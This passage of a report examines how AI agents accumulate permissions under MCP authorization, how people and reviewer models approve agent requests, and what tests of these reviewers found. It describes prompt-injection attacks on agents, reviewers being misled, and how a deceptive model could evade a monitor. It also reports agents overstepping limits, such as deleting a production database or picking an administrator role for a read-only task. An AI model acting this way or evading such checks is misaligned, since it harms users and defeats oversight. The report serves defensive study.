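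The immediate fault was in the client, which overwrote its stored scopes instead of adding to them. But the specification had never told clients to keep their old scopes when adding new ones, and Soormally argues that the specification's advice to servers conflicted with RFC 6750, the OAuth standard that defines the error. Under RFC 6750, a refusal lists the scopes that the requested resource needs. A server that also lists the client's old scopes has to work them out from the token, and its refusal no longer lists only what the call needs.

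Soormally asked that servers list only the scopes the call needs, that clients keep the running total, and that the specification make clear that the listed scopes are necessary for the call but are not the complete set to request. The July specification contains all three changes, which came through proposal SEP-2350. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes list that proposal among six authorization changes in the version that its maintainers locked on 21 May.

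*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), a proposed addition to the TypeScript SDK, originally had servers add the client's existing scopes to every refusal. After a reviewer pointed to SEP-2350, the developer made this optional and turned it off by default. The reviewer also noted that the specification's example refusal now listed one scope instead of three.

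### The invoice agent's growing token

Under the union rule, the invoice agent's client requests a longer list of scopes each time. The last column shows the requests of a client that overwrites its scopes, as WunderGraph's test client did.

| Step | Scope the server asks for | Request under the union rule | Request from an overwriting client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoices:read | invoices:read | invoices:read |
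| 4 | mail:read | invoices:read, mail:read | mail:read |
| 7 | mail:send | invoices:read, mail:read, mail:send | mail:send |
| 10 | payments:write | invoices:read, mail:read, mail:send, payments:write | payments:write |

If the user consents to everything, the third column is also what the token covers. With R for the set the client has requested and C for the scopes in the latest refusal, the rule is:

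Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ Cₙ₊₁

A union contains both of its parts, so a step-up can never shrink the requested set. Over the 12 steps, the agent holds 30 permission-steps, the same number as in the earlier design that keeps each grant to the end.

The overwriting client does better on this count. It holds only the 12 permission-steps that the task uses, because the invoice job never returns to an earlier permission. Real jobs usually do. The agent would probably want to look at invoice 318 again before reversing the payment, which would start the loop. The union rule saves the user a consent page whenever an agent returns to an earlier kind of work, but the agent also keeps permissions it has finished with. The specification's reason for the rule is to keep permissions "needed for other operations", but the rule also keeps permissions that no later operation needs, because a general-purpose client can't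 tell which those are.

If the services were split between three MCP servers, the client would hold three separate tokens, because each server must reject tokens issued for another. A thief who stole one token would get less access, but the agent could still use all three, so its total access would not shrink.

The specification is also inconsistent about whether the client carries forward previously granted scopes, as one passage says, or previously requested ones, as the steps of the procedure say. Suppose the finance manager refuses mail:send at step 7, and the agent moves on from the supplier query to the duplicate payment. A client that follows the steps literally will request mail:send again along with payments:write, and a manager who wants the payment fixed may grant both. The security guidance does advise clients to remember recent denials, though its stated purpose is to prevent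 repeated requests for the same scope.

A server can make an agent's set of scopes grow faster than the task requires. Under the same Model Context Protocol guidance, a server may list only the scopes needed for the call, but the recommended approach adds related scopes that are often used with them. A third approach adds scopes the client may need soon. If the server answered the mail search at step 4 with both mail:read and mail:send, the user would see one fewer consent page, but the agent could then send mail while reading outsiders' messages, as under the broad grant. The guidance warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts, but reading and sending mail are clearly related.

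One advantage of the union rule for the principal is that each request contains all the client's scopes for that server, so the authorization server could show the user the full set and ask about all of it. That would come close to the first test of erosion. MCP doesn't require this, so an authorization server that displays only the new scope also complies.

### Can an agent lose a scope?

The July specification has no step in which a client gives up a scope, but under Hardt's OAuth standard, the authorization server may ignore some or all of the requested scopes, because of its own policy or the user's instructions. It must tell the client if the granted scopes differ from those requested. The MCP guidance also permits this and advises tool servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes. At step 10, the company's authorization server could therefore issue a token for invoices:read and payments:write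 and leave out both mail scopes.

This is the most useful control in the procedure because the agent cannot override it. But the authorization server must determine whether the agent has finished with the mail, and a list of scopes doesn't contain that information. If the server wrongly treats the mail work as finished, the next mail search fails and starts another step-up. To determine this more accurately, the server would need a record of the task, such as the approved mandate in McGuinness's design.

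A client can also narrow its own access token. Access tokens should be short-lived, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, so many clients use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones. A client using its refresh token may request all or some of the scopes the user granted, but no others. For the last three steps, the invoice agent's client could get an access token with only payments:write, which would limit the damage if someone stole that token.

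A refresh token keeps its original scope even when the client uses it to request a narrower access token. In *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a thread on the OAuth mailing list, a developer described a system where a client that narrowed its request from three scopes to two could not get the third back. The developer considered this closer to least privilege. Madden (2024) replied by quoting the standard, which requires a new refresh token to have the same scope as the one the client used to get it. A client that narrows its access token can therefore widen it again without asking the user, much as the invoice agent could after giving its helper a narrowed macaroon.

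Short-lived access tokens do not solve this either. A client that refreshes without specifying scopes gets everything the user originally granted by default, so payments:write returns with each new token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents the union rule and the specification's advice on refresh tokens as support for long-running agents that discover new needs as they work. They do support such agents, but together they also let authority from an early step last as long as the agent runs.

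When a client's access token has expired and the client has no refresh token, the server answers with a 401 and the user has to authorise the client again. The client could then request only the scopes the current call needs, or all the scopes it had accumulated before. SamMorrowDrums observed in May 2026 that neither SEP-2350 nor the draft specification covered this case. A proposed change to the Python SDK treated it as the natural time to drop old scopes. The July specification has no rule for this case, but its general advice to include earlier scopes when re-authorising favours keeping them.

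Apart from that, someone can revoke the token. This removes every scope at once, including those the agent still needs.

### A scope does not prove that anyone is present

Suppose the finance manager grants payments:write at 10 a.m., and at 1 p.m. the agent reverses a different payment. The token is valid and has the right scope, so the server does not return a 403. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which an agent deletes a production database with a scope that the user granted three hours earlier. Step-up authorization responds to a missing permission, so it isn't triggered in either case.

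The IETF's *OAuth Auth Challenge* (2023), also known as RFC 9470, addresses whether the user has logged in recently and securely enough, rather than which scopes the token has. A server can refuse a call with a 401 and the error insufficient_user_authentication, and state how recent or strong the login must be. For instance, an online shop might require a stronger login for expensive purchases. The client then has the user log in again, and the token's scopes can stay the same.

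WorkOS, which sells login software and has an interest in the subject, points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted RFC 9470. The list of standards in MCP's *Authorization* specification confirms this. Demands for a fresh login and demands for more scopes have similar names, which makes them dangerously easy to confuse. A client that mistook the first for the second would gain authority just when the server required proof that someone was present.

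An MCP server can still ask the user to confirm a particular action. It pauses the call and returns a question, such as whether to delete three files, and the client collects the answer and repeats the call. The server receives only the client's reply, so it cannot verify that a person was asked. For more certainty, the server can send the user to a web page outside the client's control, where the server must check the identity of whoever opens the link.

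WorkOS recommends that such an approval require a fresh login, cover one user and one exact operation (including its arguments), expire quickly, and work only once. An approval to reverse invoice 318 would then not work for any other invoice, as with a carefully worded discharge for a macaroon. The agent's token would still contain payments:write, but that scope alone would no longer be enough to move money.

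### Where the procedure does not apply

Authorization is optional in MCP, and many agents work outside this procedure. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates with the client through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of using MCP authorization. Unless it is sandboxed, such a server typically runs with the same privileges as the client, so the agent may reach the user's files without receiving a 403 error.

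Some agents act on their own behalf and log in with their own credentials, so there is no user to send to a consent page. The specification allows their clients to attempt a step-up or abandon the call. If they attempt one, the authorization server has to decide by policy or reach a person some other way.

Even where the procedure applies, support has been uneven. On 23 February 2026, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that version 2.4.21 of the code editor Cursor displayed the insufficient-scope error but gave the user no way to consent during the session, so the user had to log out and start again. The person who replied was struggling to find an MCP server with limited scopes to test against, because all the ones they used granted the full permissions of the user's account. This is only one reply, but if it is typical, many agents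 had no narrower scope to start from.

*Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes another mismatch. In OpenAI's documentation for app developers, servers returned the error inside an ordinary response, while the MCP specification called for a 403. On 26 May 2026, SamMorrowDrums wrote that GitHub's MCP server would keep including old scopes in its refusals at least until VS Code applied the union rule.

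Support improved over the summer. koic (2026) merged step-up work for the Ruby SDK on 13 June. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the final specification on the day it came out, 28 July, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support across the company's own products as still rolling out. These announcements do not show how each application handles a refusal, because the specification recommends step-up and the union rule but requires neither.

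In September, WorkOS still cited reports of clients that held a valid refresh token and never showed the user the request for more scopes. Refreshing a token cannot add scopes, so an agent in such a client is stuck with its narrow grant. If the user can fix this only by logging out and authorising everything again, they have a good reason to grant more than the task needs next time.

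## How carefully do people decide on an agent's requests?

Tokens and scopes can limit what an agent can do, but someone still has to decide whether to raise the limit, and that person is often busy with something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how well people make such decisions. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users see scope requests in much the same kind of dialogue, though many of Claude Code's prompts are not scope requests.

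### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

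The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while a reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have already approved so much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI company Perplexity considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it on purpose.

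With so many testers, sampling error could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain, because each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not report how many were in each group. The late group may also have included a larger share of careless testers to begin with, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

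The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82.2% of surveyed software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers may well have seen the study's environment that way. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figure while arguing that a reviewer model should replace manual approval as the default.

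In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, not of the result for people.

### What an approval rate leaves out

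Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, put the figure at 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but it also accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is careful. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous, and two users treat harmless requests alike. If one refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses only 13.6% of them, their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. An organisation that wants to know whether its approvers protect it therefore has to measure how often they refuse dangerous requests.

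It is hard to measure how carefully people review requests in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rare and nobody labels them. Testers can plant some, as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a similar check for financial firms, in which reviewers receive proposals with material errors and the system blocks them before they take effect. If the reviewers approve these proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it was configured to have.

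Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused ordinary prompts, but Claude Code users overall refuse 3%. If the testers did the same, they refused dangerous commands far more often than ordinary ones early in a session (17% against 3%) but only slightly more often after 50 prompts (5% against 3%). By then, their approval would hardly have depended on what the agent asked for, which is one of the two kinds of erosion. This comparison is only suggestive because it mixes two groups of people.

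### Why people might reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. This suggests that agents should ask rarely and about the whole job. A plan can describe the work in ordinary language and show all its steps, so the finance manager could judge the invoice agent's permissions together.

But a permission prompt is for deciding whether a command may run, while a plan review is for deciding whether the plan is a good way to do the job. A user can reject a safe plan because it is clumsy or one step needs changing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. Among them, 65% cited the agent misunderstanding the task, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. If people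 reject plans for similar reasons, much of the 39% has little to do with safety. Users who review plans may also be more careful than others, or have harder tasks.

The 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% figure because it does not show which plans people reject. A fair test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count the refusals, but Anthropic reports no such test. Even if the user reads a plan closely, they would still have to decide separately on a request that nobody foresaw, such as the one to reverse the duplicate payment.

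### Refusal rates in other experiments

Independent experiments have produced different results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

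*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found much less vigilance. Its 303 participants did realistic work, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Of those who saw only a static notice about risks, 8.6% reported something unusual.

| Experiment | What participants were doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | 13.6% refused the dangerous command |
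| Li and colleagues | Everyday and professional tasks | 8.6% noticed a possible problem |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judging an agent's requests | Refused 45.0% of unsafe requests |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Judging an agent's actions | Refused 59.6% of overreaching actions |

People judged requests much better when that was their whole job than when they were trying to get other work done. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but the experiments differ in other ways. The two experiments with high refusal rates involved only 12 or 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests were bad, which keeps a reviewer alert. A developer who meets one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed a deception,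 not whether they refused permission, so their result supports Anthropic's only loosely.

In the simulated day, some participants also approved requests that they had ruled out at the start. Before the day began, participants said which actions the assistant could take freely, which it should ask about first, and which it should never take. Among the 35 people who then wrote their own standing rules, the assistant asked 56 times to do something the participant had said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 approved at least one. Some may have had a good reason to go beyond the limits they had stated minutes before.

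### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys suggest that many developers do not read agents' requests closely. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

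Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approve at least one type of action without close review, including internet access, destructive commands and reading secrets. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. All these figures are self-reported, so they are more likely to understate carelessness than to overstate it.

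Records of code review show a similar change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a person's reviews to the last, and the people whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

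Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing trust alone, but their evidence can't settle the question. Reviewers may have commented less because they found fewer faults, and the researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Planting faulty changes would help answer this question too.

### Would better prompts help?

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved actions inside a sandbox. This reduction does not show whether users judge the remaining prompts any better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often with a model in which each request tires the reviewer. In that model, sending every action to a person is less safe than sending only some. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulates fatigue,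 but the ranking of its policies depends on how quickly people are assumed to tire. It concludes more cautiously that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain.

In the simulated-day experiment, real people who saw fewer prompts blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions. Participants who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. Those who set standing rules saw about 11 prompts, and they and their rules together blocked about 40%. Most of the shortfall came from actions that participants approved when the assistant asked. In another group, a model screened out some prompts, leaving 10, and participants blocked 53.9%. A day of 18 actions gives fatigue little time to build up, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week.

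Changing when the agent asks can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. These results don't show whether people also catch more of the agent's dangerous steps.

Interrupting people may make them more vigilant. Li and colleagues found that 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong when given a static notice, compared with 20% when a reminder stayed on the screen and 25% when an alert interrupted their work. The gain depended on how easily participants could check for problems. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for an agent that handled cover letters, but only from 9.3% to 15% for one that handled email. Participants who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the problem often trusted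 the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

Many permission prompts give people little to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

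Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt explains more. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. The researchers compared four prompts, each of which 20 people used:

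| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

According to the consequence statement given to the reviewer, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement didn't cover whether this broke the user's limits.

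Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Stating the consequence as well brought a further gain of about eight percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with or without the statement. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests as the prompts grew more detailed. Because half the requests were unsafe, the experiment probably understates how much people's attention would fade in ordinary use.

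The better prompt, the consequence statement, also takes about twice as long to answer as the short description. At the median speeds, 100 requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. A finance manager who gets three requests a week can easily spare the extra time, but a developer who gets a hundred a day probably can't, and may soon go back to approving them without reading them.

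## Do reviewer models guard the boundary better than people?

A developer who gets a hundred requests a day can hand them to a reviewer model, a separate AI model that approves or denies them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex offers this as an option, and Anthropic's Claude Code does it by default. A research system called ToolFence also lets the reviewer issue new, narrowly limited permissions. A reviewer model doesn't get tired, but it has to infer what the user would want from what they have already written.

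### Codex and its sandbox

Codex runs commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally read files, edit those in the project folder and run commands there, but it can't use the network. To act outside the sandbox, it makes a scope request called an escalation request, which the user answers by default.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a reviewer model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that frequent prompts had led users to turn the sandbox off or write very broad exceptions. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

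With Auto-review on, a request goes through these steps:

1. The agent reaches the sandbox boundary and requests approval for an action.
2. A second Codex agent, the reviewer, receives the request and a shortened transcript of the session. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.
3. The reviewer assesses how risky the action is and whether the user has authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions outright.
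4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it denies the request, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. The instruction also rules out workarounds that reach the same result.
5. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change and the agent must ask again the next time it needs to cross them. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the override and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

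Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 crossed the boundary. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would otherwise have been interrupted 720 times.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible that the user didn't intend. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, but that figure covers only three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

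In tests, people and AI models were able to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the researchers don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, because the reviewer judges only the requests it receives. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox without making one.

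### If seven of the 720 requests were harmful

The table illustrates what the detection rates could mean in practice if 7 of the 720 requests were harmful. That number is assumed, and these are not the seven requests that Auto-review denied. The table applies the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's study of human testers and the 90.3% rate from OpenAI's test of overeager actions.

| Detection rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests that pass |
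|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (human testers) | 0.95 | 6.05 |
| 90.3% (Auto-review) | 6.32 | 0.68 |

On these figures, people would let through about six harmful requests and the reviewer fewer than one. But the two rates are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tests run by different companies. Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, while OpenAI's reviewer judged synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which may have been easier or harder to recognise. Neither rate necessarily applies to Codex's requests in real work.

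As with people, a reviewer model's overall approval rate isn't enough to judge how well it guards the boundary. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if all of them were harmless, about as many as it denied in OpenAI's illustration.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode can work without a sandbox. Its reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks most actions that fixed rules haven't already settled. Reading a file or editing one in the project folder usually needs no review, but most shell commands do. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that deliberately errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, it checks again, this time reasoning through the case. In Anthropic's early tests on 10,000 real actions, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless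 actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to show their reviewers different information. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of tool calls. Anthropic's original classifier saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier, and tool results because they might contain injected instructions. It found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without it, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier may not know whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

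In the tester study, Anthropic gave the classifier the same 1,053 commands that the testers reviewed. The classifier blocked 89% of them, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5% of its misses, so people who review as these testers did would add very little as a second check.

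The classifier does worse when an action is less obviously wrong. It missed 17% (about nine) of the 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from its employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number" and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

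Outside testing later improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. The classifier also improved on the unseen set alone, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

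### What the real sessions show

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. "Severe" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

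Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so these percentages don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If, for example, those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with severe unrequested harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, making auto mode look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session, so the comparison doesn't show which is safer.

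The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. The result agrees in direction with the tester study but is weaker evidence, because the tester study gave people and the classifier the same commands.

Another comparison, between auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, mostly measures how well the agents resist attacks on their own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode reduced the Claude models' rate to zero, but there were almost no successful attacks left for it to stop. Auto-review reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's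 rate to 5.83%, a cut of about 69%. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### Actions that a reviewer may never approve

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to a model's judgement of what the user wants. Anthropic's configuration guide divides the classifier's rules into hard and soft denials. A hard denial applies even if the user explicitly asks for the action. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. Users and organisations can add others. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

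The user can clear a soft denial by asking for the exact action, such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository. An organisation can also write exceptions for actions its staff need regularly. But a developer's own exception can override an organisation's soft denial, so soft denials don't set a firm limit on what an agent may do. Hard denials are stricter, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under one.

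An administrator can write a permission rule that blocks matching calls before they reach the classifier, so the limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But it is easy to write such a rule too narrowly, because the same operation can often take several forms.

Reviewers can also catch a request for too much authority. Anthropic reports that someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked it. A busy person could easily approve a role with a familiar name, especially if it would make the billing task work.

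### Commands whose effects depend on the project

Commands that look routine but run harmful code are a problem for reviewer models as well as for people. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a project. In one project it deletes only temporary build files, but in another the same command deletes the source code because of a mistake in the project's build instructions.

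Their system, Caper, runs each command before the reviewer decides whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of an isolated environment, runs the command there without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

With Caper, 6.7% of 682 coding tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode. Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test, so its result does not measure the product Anthropic's customers normally use. The results still suggest that a reviewer makes better decisions when it can see a command's effects.

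This approach suits coding better than the invoice job. Caper can restore a deleted file in its isolated environment, but it can't recall an email from a supplier's inbox or undo a bank payment. A reviewer has to judge those actions before they happen.

### How ToolFence turns a denied call into a grant

Auto-review and auto mode mostly decide whether an action may run. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) can also add a permission to the agent's mandate during a task. It combines a reviewer model with a program that enforces exact limits without a language model.

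Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to reconcile October's invoices and resolve any disagreements with suppliers. The initial permissions cover reading invoices but not sending mail. When the agent tries to write to a supplier, ToolFence handles the missing permission as follows:

1. The enforcement program finds no permission for the call and denies it.
2. It records a pending proposal that contains the task, the tool, the exact arguments and the current stage of the work. The proposal can also include the number of uses requested. It gives the agent no new authority.
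3. An isolated reviewer model checks whether the user's request calls for this step.
4. If the reviewer approves, the program issues a grant for those exact arguments, with a limit on the number of uses. Here it might allow one message to the supplier's address.
5. The agent proposes the call again. The program checks it against the grant and reserves the use before sending the message.
6. A successful call uses up the grant. If the program can confirm that nothing happened, it returns the use. If it can't tell, it keeps the use reserved so that the agent can't send the message twice.

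The tools' output can never give the agent new authority. An invoice can supply the supplier's address if the permission names the invoice as the source for that address. But if an email contains the words "the agent may now make payments", the program treats them only as data. The reviewer or the system's trusted host must approve every new permission.

ToolFence prevents an attacker from writing a permission directly, but outside text can still influence what the agent proposes, and the reviewer can approve a bad proposal. It therefore depends on the reviewer to recognise which steps the user's task requires.

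The reviewer is also instructed to deny any action that serves a goal the user didn't request, which limits how far a mandate can grow. Writing to a supplier is a step towards resolving a disagreement, but reversing a duplicate payment is arguably a new goal. A strict reviewer would refuse the reversal, however useful, and leave the amendment to the finance manager.

### What happened in the ToolFence tests

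The researchers tested ToolFence on several benchmarks. AgentDojo contains 97 everyday tasks in areas such as banking and travel, along with planted instructions that try to redirect the agent. AgentLAB uses longer attacks that develop over several steps. With the Qwen3-max model as the agent, the results were:

| Measure | Without ToolFence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% |
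| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Successful attacks, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, AgentLAB | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence stopped every attack on AgentDojo and lowered the task completion rate by two percentage points. On AgentLAB it prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 29.4% still succeeded. Li, Cao and Xiao attribute some of these failures to reviewers that approved permissions whose limits on arguments and uses were too broad to protect the user.

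Another of their experiments tested whether scope requests make an agent less safe. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on a benchmark with several kinds of attack and removed ToolFence's ability to grant permissions during a task. The attack success rate barely changed, falling from 5.1% to 4.8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. When they kept the grants and removed the checks on arguments, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time. In this test, letting the agent gain permissions did little harm as long as each permission had narrow limits.

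The researchers then compared grants of different widths on a set of authorised and unauthorised calls. When a grant named only the tool, 89% of the unauthorised calls in the banking tests passed. When it also limited the source of the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses, about 6% passed. Both versions allowed every authorised call. However, most of the calls blocked by the extra limits were ones the researchers had deliberately added, either made at the wrong stage or exceeding their allowed uses. The results show that the limits work as designed, but they don't measure how often such violations would occur in practice.

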